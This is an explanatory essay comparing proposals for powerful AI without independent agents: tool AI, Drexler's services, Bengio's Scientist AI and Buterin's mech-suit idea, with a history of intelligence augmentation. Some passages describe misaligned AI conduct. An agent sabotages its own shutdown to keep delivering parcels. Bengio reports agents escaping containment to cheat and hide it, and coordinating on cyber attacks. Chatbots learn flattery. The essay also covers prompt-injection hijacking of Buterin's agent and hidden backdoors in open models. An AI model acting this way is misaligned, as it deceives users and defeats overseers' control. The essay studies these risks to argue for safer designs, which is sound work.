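# AI as mech suits, comprehensive AI services and Scientist AI: three proposals for powerful AI without independent agents

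## Why some people want powerful AI that is not an agent

An AI agent chooses and carries out its own sequence of actions to reach a goal. The leading AI companies are building increasingly general agents, and much of the debate about AI safety concerns how to give them acceptable goals. Some researchers and technologists would prefer to build no independent agents, or only tightly limited ones. They hope that systems with no goals of their own can produce the medicines, software and scientific results that people expect from very capable AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants AI that works like a mech suit for the human mind. The engineer Eric Drexler describes a world of comprehensive AI services, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without acting.

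### Agents, goals and misalignment

Suppose a customer tells a program to get her to Lisbon by Friday, and it compares fares, buys a ticket and rebooks when the flight is cancelled. That program is an agent, while a website that only lists flights is not. Many systems fall between the two, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree. Agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, the paper's term for the range of actions open to a system. The paper gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world.

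Goal-directed behaviour adjusts to circumstances to keep producing the same result. A houseplant bends towards the window, and bends the other way after someone turns the pot. Bengio uses this example in his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* to explain what he means by saying that an AI system "seeks" something. The word is shorthand for a mechanism and doesn't imply consciousness. It is useful because it helps people predict what the system will do next.

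Misalignment occurs when an AI system steers toward outcomes its developers and users did not intend. The most familiar example is flattery by chatbots. Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, and raters often give higher marks to what they want to hear than to what is true, so the chatbots learn to flatter. Researchers call this goal misspecification, because the developers rewarded the wrong thing. Even when developers reward the right thing, a system may learn a goal that produces good behaviour throughout training and testing but leads to unintended behaviour in use, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

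Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. It would be as far ahead of people in law, chemistry, programming and persuasion as a pocket calculator already is in arithmetic.

Much of the worry about agents comes from the argument that an agent can develop subgoals nobody gave it. Suppose a haulage firm gives an agent the single goal of delivering parcels on time, and the firm's engineers plan to switch the agent off at noon for repairs. The agent compares plans by their predicted effect on deliveries, and it predicts that the afternoon's parcels will be late unless something delays the engineers. It therefore looks for a way to delay the engineers, even though nobody told it to stay switched on.

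The same result falls out of the arithmetic of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers use for today's agents. Such training aims at the largest expected total of discounted future rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number between zero and one that makes later rewards count for less. Switching the system off at step T removes every term from T onwards. If those terms are positive, preventing the switch-off raises the total, unless doing so loses more reward than those terms add.

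Researchers call subgoals of this kind instrumental goals, because they help with almost any further goal. Besides self-preservation, Bengio and colleagues list self-improvement, knowledge of one's environment, and control over it and the people in it. The argument holds only if the system selects actions by their predicted consequences and can take some action that affects whether it stays on. People who want powerful AI without agents are trying to make sure that at least one of these conditions is not met.

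### The tool AI exchange of 2012

An early and influential version of the idea came from outside AI research. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped run, did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute. The institute was a small charity that hoped to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, so that the first vastly superhuman system would have goals in harmony with human ones. Karnofsky thought this was close to hopeless. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% once someone switched the system on, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory, because any small error would be enough and no experiments would have been done to catch it.

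He proposed dropping the goal. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and see another. The software does not try to maximise any quantity in the world, so deceiving people would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by their instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions also score well. He observed that in nearly all existing software, a programmer can separate the calculating from the executing and leave the executing out, and he expected the same of very advanced AI. One objection is that a tool would have to gather data, which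 is itself a kind of acting. Karnofsky answered that the tool takes D as fixed and can recommend that people collect more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied later that year. He granted that a planning system which only makes suggestions might be the best design, but denied that it was obviously the best or that it would let its builders avoid the hard problems.

Yudkowsky replied in part that no planner can score every possible action, so it must search cleverly, and what it finds depends on how it searches. His example was Rubik's Cube. Computer scientists took about thirty years to show that twenty moves are always enough to solve it, and they needed new mathematics and new programs to do so. A tool that outdoes humanity on problems of that kind has to do original research and write its own code, which is very different from looking up a route.

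Yudkowsky's stronger objection concerned how a tool would present its recommendations. A chess computer can recommend a pawn move, but its full reason is a tree of billions of positions. A tool might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could check unaided that the protein will fold as promised. Someone must therefore specify what counts as a good explanation, and Yudkowsky thought this would bring the danger back. He used an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system answers that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost. A system that chooses its words based on what will happen after someone reads them is acting on the world through the reader.

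How far this damages tool AI depends on what the builders select the output for. If the system searches for the sentence that leads to the best result once spoken, the search rewards manipulation. The builders could instead have it search for a plan that would work if a person carried it out, and then describe the plan by fixed rules. A plan that sounds repellent would then score as well as an attractive one, so the search would not favour persuasion. The user might still miss a flaw in the plan, but the system would not have designed the plan to hide it. This seems a real answer to Yudkowsky, but a partial one, because someone still has to write the rules of description. Bengio's design uses much the same idea.

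Karnofsky also assumed that programmers could see the calculating step in the code and stop there. That assumption has held up less well, because developers now train neural networks whose inner steps nobody writes. A network may come out of training with goal-directed behaviour that its designers never specified. This is called implicit agency, and developers cannot remove it by deleting a line of code that says "execute".

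### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Two years after the exchange the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the options in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished four types of advanced AI:

- An oracle does nothing but answer questions.
- A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range.
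- A tool is a system that its makers did not design to show goal-directed behaviour.

The types overlap. An oracle could be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, or it could be an agent whose only permitted action is to answer. According to *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom also held that each type could more or less emulate the others. For example, someone could ask an oracle for the best next step towards a goal, carry it out, report what happened and ask again. If a short program replaces the person, the oracle becomes the planning part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could do this to their own non-agentic system, and they call for technical, legal and security measures against it.

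So the four types can ultimately achieve the same things, but people try to keep control of them in different ways. Bostrom warned that ranking them by safety is harder than it looks. A perfectly obedient oracle, for example, still does whatever its owner has in mind. The reading guide suggests placing the types along two scales: how far the system acts on its own preferences, and how much say people continue to have in what it does. More human oversight usually means the machine has less need to direct itself, but a person who must understand and approve every decision slows the whole system down. The guide also raises the possibility that well-overseen AI would lose out to AI that runs without supervision.

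### Agents in late 2026

Developers have meanwhile built agents that, by late 2026, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks this trend in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by estimating the length of task, in hours of expert human work, that an agent completes half the time. Its measurements became unreliable above 16 hours, and in November 2026 it added much longer tasks. Agents remain weaker where success is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) likewise found that none of six recent models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets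 for its own employees. Even so, anyone who now proposes powerful AI without agents is asking the industry to change course.

In a September 2026 post, Bengio cites the recent behaviour of AI agents as a reason to want powerful AI that is not an agent. He writes that over the preceding months, agents had taken actions that would count as crimes if a person took them. Some had broken out of their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, and had tried to avoid detection while doing it. Some had coordinated with one another towards goals nobody had specified, including cyber attacks.

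Bengio traces this to the way companies train the models. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, and it picks up patterns that reflect the writers' goals, including self-preservation. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for reaching correct answers, completing tasks with software tools, and pleasing human raters or AI systems that stand in for them. Pleasing raters is a vague goal, and a model can meet it by flattering or deceiving them. After training, the model keeps behaving as if it were still being rewarded. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding whatever earns the reward, so Bengio infers that the misbehaviour could become more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers change the principles of training.

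He offers these as hypotheses, and he is hardly neutral, since he is promoting an alternative. The incidents do not by themselves show that agents must behave this way, but they make it harder to treat unintended goals as only a hypothetical problem for future machines.

### Three proposals and an older tradition

The oldest alternative is intelligence augmentation, which means improving people's own ability to think and act through interfaces, brain-computer links or biology. The idea dates back to the 1950s. Its advocates want the added ability to be in the person rather than in a separate machine.

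In a 2025 post on X quoted by BlockTempo, Vitalik Buterin contrasted AI as "independent self-replicating intelligent life" with AI as "mecha suits for the human mind". He proposes the second, in which AI multiplies a person's abilities while that person stays in control.

Drexler set out his model in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He treats general intelligence as a property of a growing collection of AI services, each of which performs a task with bounded results, resources and time. Some of these services develop new ones, so AI could speed up its own development without a central self-improving agent.

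Bengio wants to build a system around a Predictor, which estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals for what people do with the estimates. Scientists could consult it directly. Companies could use it as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action may cause and blocks the action if the estimate is above a set threshold.

These proposals answer different worries, but three questions apply to each. The first is who stays in charge. A person steering a suit, an organisation assigning tasks to services and an official setting a guardrail's threshold hold different kinds of power. The second is what the proposal forbids. A system that is barred from carrying out actions can still manipulate its readers, and a ban on long-term goals still permits a great deal of short-term action. The third is what happens when rivals build agents anyway. Karnofsky answered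 that objection in 2012 by saying that security measures should stop people from launching unsafe agents. He had in mind a reckless programmer in a hurry for power, whereas in 2026 the largest AI companies launch agents as ordinary products.

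## Intelligence augmentation from the 1950s to the present

In the 1950s, a scientist usually handed a problem to a programmer and waited days for a printout. The first people to write about augmenting intelligence wanted machines that could help with the thinking itself. AI agents did not exist yet, so these writers were not worried about them. Most assumed that a person would stay involved throughout, but the earliest did not.

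### Ashby on amplifying choice

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby ended *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with a few pages on amplifying intelligence. He started from ordinary amplifiers, such as a crane. The driver moves a lever to lift a locomotive off the quay, but burning coal supplies all the energy for the lifting, and the driver only directs the work. Ashby thought the engineer who designs the crane is right that it amplifies nothing, since it never puts out more energy than it takes in, and that the man who has to get the ships loaded is also right to see a very real amplification.

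He then applied the idea to choosing. In his account, solving a problem means picking the right element from a set of possibilities, such as the right word or the right path across a field. Many intelligence tests score exactly this, so "intellectual power" might be the same thing as "power of appropriate selection". An engineer can measure selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Ashby's example was a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day. Over a year that makes 36,500 choices between warming and cooling, or 36,500 bits. If building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits' worth of choices, the builder gains

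36,500 ÷ 1,000 = 36.5

bits of correct selection for every bit spent. The rest comes from the surroundings, because the thermostat reads the temperature from the water and never has to ask its owner.

A few well-organised choices can achieve a lot. Ashby imagined someone searching for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. Testing a million atoms a second would be hopeless. But if the searcher could repeatedly ask which half of the remaining atoms includes the right one, about 243 questions would be enough, since log₂(10⁷³) ≈ 243. At one question a second, the search would take just over four minutes.

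Ashby's thermostat is an odd precursor to the mech suit, because once it works, its owner can leave. Ashby even hoped that people would use the same method to build a regulator with much more than human capacity, which could manage the ills of society. Its builders would have amplified their power to choose only in the sense that they chose the machine, and the same is true of the developer of an autonomous agent. Amplification in Ashby's sense therefore doesn't require a person to stay in control.

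### Licklider's partnership

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave people a continuing role in working with computers. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tried to record what he did while working, because he had found no such study of scientific work. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise. Each experimenter had used a different measure of speech against noise, so he spent several hours converting the figures before he could see the answer, which then took a few seconds. He admitted that he had mostly chosen his problems by how much clerical work they would take.

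The 85% figure comes from one person, as Licklider knew, but it gives a sense of what such a partnership could gain. If a machine did that 85% instantly and the person's part took as long as before, the work would go about 6.7 times faster (1 ÷ 0.15). A faster computer could not improve on that, so any further gain would have to come from people doing their 15% more quickly or giving some of it to the machine.

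Licklider wanted people to set the goals, propose hypotheses, judge the results and deal with improbable situations that no program covered. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data and plot the results. He contrasted this with some large control systems of his day, in which the remaining operators mainly did whatever engineers had failed to automate. Much of his paper lists missing equipment, including computers that many people could share and displays as convenient as a pencil and pad.

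Licklider did not expect the arrangement to last, and he conceded that machines alone would do most of the thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had guessed that it would be 1980 before machines could do much military problem-solving by themselves. Licklider reckoned this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He thought those years should be the most creative in history. He wrote that people would supply the goals "at least in the early years", but did not discuss the later years.

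### Engelbart's trained human

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to make people better able to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He considered this urgent, and warned in a shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, that the complexity of human problems was growing even faster than population and output.

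Engelbart began with human limits. People can act on the world only through a few motor channels, chiefly the hands and voice, and can learn about it only through the senses. They still manage large problems because they break them into small steps. Each larger ability depends on smaller ones. Someone who writes a memo, for example, has to decide what to argue, put the points in order, find the words and form the letters.

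Hardly any of these abilities come from biology alone. People grow up with artefacts, meaning physical objects for handling things and symbols. They also acquire a language, which in Engelbart's broad sense covers the concepts people use to divide up the world and the symbols for them. They learn methods for organising their work, and they need training to use any of this well. Engelbart therefore treated a trained human, together with language, artefacts and methods, as a single unit. Testing the computer or the person alone would miss most of what makes the pair effective.

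A change to one part can alter all the others. Engelbart demonstrated this by tying a brick to a pencil and trying to write with it. Anyone who had to write that way would take fewer notes and make fewer drafts, which would change how they handled any problem that needs notes. He also imagined a better tool, a writing machine that could copy passages from old drafts into new ones. People would then write down loose thoughts early and rearrange them later, which makes little sense when every revision means retyping the page.

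In 1987 remarks reproduced in *The Augmentation System Framework* (1988), Engelbart recalled spending two years building this framework. By then he also counted organisational structures as part of the system. The approach implies that improvement is gradual, since people need time to learn new tools and invent methods that suit them. It also includes the human in the definition of the system, so a machine that did the same job without a person would not count as a better version of Engelbart's unit, however well it performed.

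### Interfaces for new ways of thinking

Carter and Nielsen (2017) applied Engelbart's approach to machine learning in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*. They distinguish cognitive outsourcing, in which a computer answers a person's question, from cognitive transformation, in which people learn to think with a new representation. Algebra and maps changed how people think in this way long before computers. Photoshop users can think of applying a clone stamp to a layer, a thought that was impossible before the program existed.

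Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. An image of one letter, 64 pixels by 64, takes 4,096 numbers to describe. Carter and Nielsen used a neural network, trained on more than 50,000 fonts, that can produce the whole letter from just 40 numbers. To make a bolding tool, they averaged the 40 numbers for a set of bold fonts and subtracted the average for a set of ordinary ones. For a font with numbers z, the bolder version is

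z + a(b − r)

where b and r are the two averages and a sets how bold the result should be. A crude program would thicken every stroke until the hole in a capital A filled up. The network had picked up from its examples that designers keep the hole open, and it lowered the bar of the A to make room. Users can build a slider for any other quality by dragging example fonts into two boxes.

The tool expands the range of operations that a person can imagine and try, but its output has defects. Many of the fonts lacked the tail on the capital Q, and heavy bolding roughened the edges. In some similar models of faces, adding a smile also made the face look more feminine, because more of the women than the men in the training pictures were smiling. Someone who learns to think with such a tool may absorb its mistakes without noticing.

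A designer can learn to use a slider in minutes, but a deeper change in representation may take years to spread. When Richard Feynman presented his diagrams for particle physics at a workshop in 1948, they baffled the audience, who much preferred Julian Schwinger's conventional algebra. Physicists only gradually found the diagrams more powerful. Carter and Nielsen admit that it is hard to measure whether an interface helps people think. The designer Bret Victor, who read their draft, opposed the work in an email reply, *Re: using AI to augment human intelligence* (2017). He also doubted their claim that augmentation and AI research had competed for money and talent, though he said they might have competed to be the dominant idea.

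Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus extended the approach to language models in *Cyborgism* (2023). They wanted to speed up AI alignment research without relying on agents, and they worked with base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. Base models drift off topic and contradict themselves. AI companies train these tendencies out, which Kees and janus believe makes the models more like agents. They would rather leave the model as it is and have a person direct it.

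Their chief example is Loom, an interface that displays text as a branching tree. The model writes several continuations of a passage. The user reads them, cuts the bad branches, picks a promising one and asks for more from that point, or goes back and tries another. The user gets far more ideas to consider than one person would produce alone, while, in their words, "the human is the only one steering". *The compleat cybornaut*, a 2023 introduction to the subject, likewise describes agency as the dangerous part of AI and the part people should keep for themselves.

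The user's control is limited, because a person choosing among five continuations can choose only from what the model has written, and over a long session those options shape the person's thinking. Kees and janus concede that researchers lack a precise account of agency, and that a team might build a system of this kind in which the agency does not come from the human. They also acknowledge that much of the evidence for the method is anecdotal.

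Loom worked immediately with existing models, but only as fast as someone could read. This creates a temptation to let the model steer itself, which Kees and janus explain with the example of a missile. Its designer can improve the shape and the aiming, but cannot predict the wind. A computer that corrects the course in flight makes the missile much more useful, but also gives it a little goal-directed behaviour. Similarly, records of how people steer Loom would be useful for training a model to steer itself. Developers have since found many other ways to keep language models on task, as the agents of late 2026 show.

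### Links to the brain

Loom still relies on the user's eyes and fingers. A brain-computer link would read and write the electrical signals of neurons directly. Buterin includes such links in his plans, but Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on strengthening human intelligence as a protection against AI, was sceptical of them in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He argued that a fast connection to a computer helps only if the computer sends back something the brain can use, and that programmers don't know how to write code that does this.

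Benson-Tilsen saw more promise in connecting brain tissue to brain tissue. Long-range wiring takes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that communication between distant regions matters for intelligence. Adding artificial wires might therefore help. He estimated in 2024 that implants provided fewer than 10,000 connections, while a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Electrodes also killed more neurons than they recorded from. A link between two people might need only about a hundredth as many connections, and he expected one to be feasible fairly soon, but he was unsure it would make either person much better at hard problems. All these methods are attractive because they could work on adults who are already alive.

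### Biological enhancement

Benson-Tilsen prefers germline engineering, making a baby from a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with high intelligence. He wants there to be many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, a level that occurs by chance about once in a trillion births. He thinks people as they are now cannot work out how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely, but people that intelligent might.

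The case rests on genetic scores that partly predict IQ. One that Benson-Tilsen cites accounts for more than 12% of the variation between people. He rounds this down to a ninth. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, or one third, so raising the score by ten standard deviations would raise expected IQ by

10 × √(1/9) ≈ 3.3 standard deviations

or about 50 points. That would be an enormous change, but it is less than half of the seven deviations he is aiming for, so the plan also needs better scores or some other source of gain. The calculation also assumes that a correlation found among ordinary genomes will hold for genomes unlike any that have existed.

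The main technical obstacle is the epigenome, the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses. Nobody fully understands how to give an engineered cell the marks that an embryo needs for healthy development. Benson-Tilsen also notes that the child cannot consent and that this is the most politically contentious method. Editing the genes of adult brains would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but he estimates that it would raise intelligence by two or three standard deviations at best.

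The wait for enhanced children to grow up may be the worst difficulty. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* (2026), a forum post recommending this work to donors, pointed out that an enhanced child would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years, so one born in 2027 would start work around 2050. In *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification*, a guide to projects that donors might fund, Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the method helps only future children and is harder to refine by trial and error than engineering.

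Some people also fear that many of the new geniuses would build AGI. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) answers with a reversal test. If making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger, and today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making them more intelligent probably would. But someone who thinks that talented researchers are driving the danger could reject the first premise, since fewer of them would mean slower progress. His better argument is that building AGI safely takes more understanding than causing a disaster. A reckless developer can keep trying until something works, while people who want a good outcome may have to get it right the first time, so extra intelligence should help the second group more. The enhanced people would still have to arrive before the reckless developer succeeds.

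### Co-improving AI at Meta

Many AI researchers hope to build systems that improve themselves without human help. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta's research laboratory FAIR argue that laboratories should instead build AI that is good at doing AI research with people, a project that could start immediately. Researchers and the AI would work together to find problems, design benchmarks and experiments, run them and study the failures. Developers would measure the AI's skill as a research partner and train it to improve, as they already do with coding.

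They expect this to be both faster and safer than self-improvement. Major advances in AI have taken researchers years of trial and error, which a good partner would shorten. People who take part in every round can also notice when the work is going in a harmful direction. The position paper offers no experiment comparing teams of humans and AI with AI working alone.

The claim about speed depends on people having something to contribute. Weston and Foerster think they do at present, because humans and AI are good at different things. But they also expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, and eventually to surpass them by a large margin on every measure. Human participation would then slow the research down, and speed would become a reason to leave people out. Yet they also want humans to remain a "necessary" part of all decision-making. People could then be necessary only because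 a rule required their involvement, and Weston and Foerster do not say who would make or enforce it.

They also propose using collaborative AI agents as partners, and they expect success to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself.

### When the machine no longer needs a partner

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) opens with that prediction, then describes self-improvement as a current concern at the major AI companies.

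Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960) estimated that about 85% of his thinking time went to preparation, most of it clerical or mechanical. A machine that takes over only this work augments a person, who is still needed for the rest, but that need ends once machines can do the rest too. Anyone who then wants to keep people involved must have a reason other than output, and some way to get rivals to do the same.

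Carter and Nielsen offer a reason, which is that learning to play chess or Go is worth the effort even if machines play better. That may be enough for the learner, but it gives a company or an army little cause to keep a human operator. Kees and janus mostly set the problem aside. They expected powerful agents to take control eventually unless people coordinated to prevent it, and they wanted to get as much useful research as possible out of language models before then. Benson-Tilsen's plan requires the world to hold off AGI for decades while the children grow up, and he lists reliably stopping AGI research among the things nobody yet knows how to do.

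## Buterin's mech suit, or AI as an extension of its operator

Buterin wants people to stay involved even after machines can manage without them, because he fears that humanity would otherwise lose its say over the future. In a post on X on 10 January 2025, he called self-replicating artificial life "AI done wrong" and mecha suits "AI done right". He warned that creating such life without the suits risks permanent human disempowerment, and said the suits would lead to a flourishing superintelligent civilisation that is still human. The post appears in CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin warns we need decentralized defenses to handle AI risks*.

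That week the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had said that AI agents could become an industry worth trillions of dollars, and someone asked Buterin whether developers should build agents at all. According to BlockTempo, he replied that people use "agent" for two different things. Sometimes they mean an AI that makes complicated plans and runs for days without anyone stepping in. More often they mean a chatbot that replaces an app's buttons and menus, which he thought was great. A month earlier he had described a crypto wallet like this, in which the owner would say what she wanted and the AI would work out the steps and warn her of any risks.

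In a December 2024 post quoted by Coinlive, Buterin said that both AGI and superintelligence frightened him. He defined AGI as AI that could keep civilisation going by itself if all humans suddenly disappeared. He put superintelligence at the point where a human in the loop no longer adds any value, which he thought chess programs had reached only in the previous ten years.

### Why Buterin wants people to merge with AI

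The thinking behind the mech suit goes back to the essay *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), which has a section called "A happy path: merge with the AIs?". Buterin is enthusiastic about most technology but makes an exception for AI, which he calls "a new type of mind" that is rapidly becoming more intelligent (quoted in FXStreet, 2023).

In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Buterin explained why he distrusts the two usual ideas of how people might live with superintelligence. One idea is a single AI under central control. There would be less of a race to build it, and someone could shut it down if things went wrong, but nobody could escape the power of whoever ran it. Buterin, who comes from Russia, pointed out that the authorities there already let a protest go ahead, identify the protesters by facial recognition and knock on their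 doors days or weeks later.

The other idea, which Buterin calls "polytheistic AI", is that every country has its own AI, and perhaps every company and person too, so that no one can take over. He said any normal theory of politics would favour this, but he doubted the balance would last because one AI could easily get far ahead of the rest.

His doubt depends on how AI grows. Suppose two systems start at 1.1 and 1.0 on some scale of capability. If both double every year, the leader stays exactly 10% ahead. But a system that helps to improve itself might grow faster the more capable it becomes. A simple version of this is

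dx/dt = x², which gives x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t)

where x₀ is the starting capability. At t = 0.9 the leader has reached 1.1 ÷ 0.01 = 110, and the other system has reached 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. A 10% lead has become an elevenfold one. Buterin thought a sudden discovery would be worse still. Whoever first found a way to multiply computing power by a hundred could use it immediately to find every other improvement before anyone else did.

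This calculation leaves out copying. If rivals can steal or work out the leader's methods within weeks, the gap may never get that wide. Buterin didn't claim to know, but he saw little reason to expect the competitors to stay close in such an unpredictable race.

He also expects somebody to build superintelligence eventually, unless a world government can stop every small group with a laptop from doing so. People working their tools by hand could not compete with a machine that thinks a thousand times faster, so in the essay he wants to bring person and machine closer together. Brain-computer links would cut each exchange between them from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain could follow, and eventually people might upload their minds to computers. He told Wiblin that superintelligence is going to run the world, and that the remaining question is whether that superintelligence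 will be an AI's or a human's.

Merging people with AI would not remove the instability, though. If a small lead among AIs can turn into a huge one, so can a small lead among merged people, and the first to merge might dominate everyone else. Buterin's remedy for concentrated power is d/acc, his programme to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in control of them.

### Steering while the AI works

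Uploading is a long way off, but Buterin thinks developers can already build tools that lead in its direction. These tools would let a person steer the AI continuously, whereas most AI products have the user type an instruction and wait. He told Wiblin that he makes some pictures for his blog with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The first result is often good enough to dazzle people, but getting a particular picture may take twenty rounds of erasing a region and redrawing it with a new prompt.

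In August 2025, Buterin complained on X that developers were trying to make AI as "agentic" as possible. He argued that more paths for human input would produce better work and be safer, according to Coinspeaker (2025). In a follow-up quoted in MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration*, he wrote that he was more excited about open-weight models with good editing functions than about models that only create from scratch. For example, if a user likes everything in a picture except the left hand, an editing model redraws only the hand, while a model that starts again may fix the hand but spoil the face.

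Steering also stops mistakes from accumulating. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake on 1% of its steps and never notices. It will complete a 200-step task without a serious mistake only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). If a person checks the work every ten steps, they never have to discard more than ten. But if the error rate falls to 0.01%, the unsupervised agent succeeds 98% of the time, and the person mostly slows it down. Buterin allowed for this by promising better output only for "quite a while going forward". The safety argument for steering should last longer, because even a rare mistake by a very capable system could do great damage.

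Buterin applied the same idea in February 2026 to the Automaton, a project by the entrepreneur Sigil Wen. Wen announced it as the first AI that earns its own existence, improves itself and replicates without a human. That is almost exactly what Buterin had called AI done wrong. CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* quotes his objection to lengthening the "feedback distance between humans and AIs". He also pointed out that this supposedly sovereign AI ran on infrastructure from OpenAI and Anthropic.

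### Limits on delegated authority

Users can't steer everything an AI does, so Buterin also wants to limit what it may do when they aren't watching. In *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (Buterin, 2026), a March talk, he said AI should be a "bicycle for the mind" and not a car whose passenger is supposed to go to sleep. His example was an agent that holds the private key to its owner's money. The owner tells it to pay for coffee, but something it reads on the internet may trick it into paying someone else. He wants people to decide which actions an AI can take alone, which need a human's confirmation and which might need confirmation from an independent model.

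He described how he does this himself in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026). A small program between the language model and his accounts lets the model read his email and Signal messages and send messages to him, but holds messages to anyone else until he approves them in a separate window. He mainly worries that a malicious message will hijack the model and make it leak his secrets or send scams to his contacts. When he tested the program with a scam email, the model refused to send it the first time, and the second time it advised him to reconsider. He still considers the approval step necessary because later attacks may be cleverer.

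He thinks it is reasonable to let the AI spend up to $100 a day without asking. An owner who looks at the account once a week can lose at most $700 before noticing. He would also limit the number of transactions and the data attached to them, since a hijacked model could use them to leak private information.

Riskier actions should need the agreement of both the human and the model. Suppose a tired owner approves 5% of fraudulent payments and the model approves 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.5% of the frauds get past both. But if whatever fools the owner always fools the model too, 5% get through, the same as with the owner alone. Buterin says only that he hopes humans and models fail in different ways. The protection also weakens if confirmation windows appear so often that the owner approves them without reading.

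Buterin's own setup is still an agent, though one with narrow permissions and a person nearby. He uses a scaffold called pi, which calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools, and the model chooses its own steps. In one test it worked out by itself how to read a file, then reported that the walk from Paris to Rome and back was 312.5 kilometres instead of 2,768.

### Local models and brain links

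Buterin prefers to run the model on his own laptop. A company that runs it on a server can read whatever he types and later use or sell the data. He used Qwen3.5:35B, an open-weight model that produced about 90 tokens (word fragments) a second on his best machine. He finds speeds below 50 tokens a second annoying. For people who can't afford such a laptop, he suggests buying one powerful computer with a group of friends and connecting to it remotely.

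The local model wrote a game of Snake on its first attempt, but it failed at a less familiar task, writing a piece of cryptographic code. Buterin tried to correct it, then tried to write the code by hand, and finally gave the problem to Anthropic's Claude, which solved it at once. He admits that local AI is "far from powerful enough" for many of the tasks he cares about most, including programming and intellectual work. He would use a stronger remote model for these, with precautions such as having the local model remove private details first and hiding who sent the request.

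So for his hardest work, the operator of the suit still depends on a company. He can't be sure he fully controls the local model either. One of Buterin's worries is hidden backdoors, which are behaviours that a model's makers deliberately train into it and that a certain trigger sets off. He notes that the makers of open models publish the weights but almost never everything that went into them. Running the model on a laptop therefore keeps the operator's files from the company that trained it, but he still can't know everything the company trained it to do.

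He hopes to replace the keyboard eventually. He told Wiblin that the tools might progress from keyboard and mouse to eye tracking and some brain scanning, and then to full brain-computer links. In August 2025 he imagined a link that would show him a work as the AI made it, detect how he felt about each part and adjust it accordingly. He wants the technology to be open source because the hardware would be reading its user's mind.

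A link like this might interfere with steering. A person's first reaction often differs from their considered judgement, and an AI that adjusts its work until the reaction is pleasant does roughly what the flattering chatbots learned to do. The designer would have to give the wearer a way to say that an unpleasant paragraph is correct and should stay.

### A version for groups

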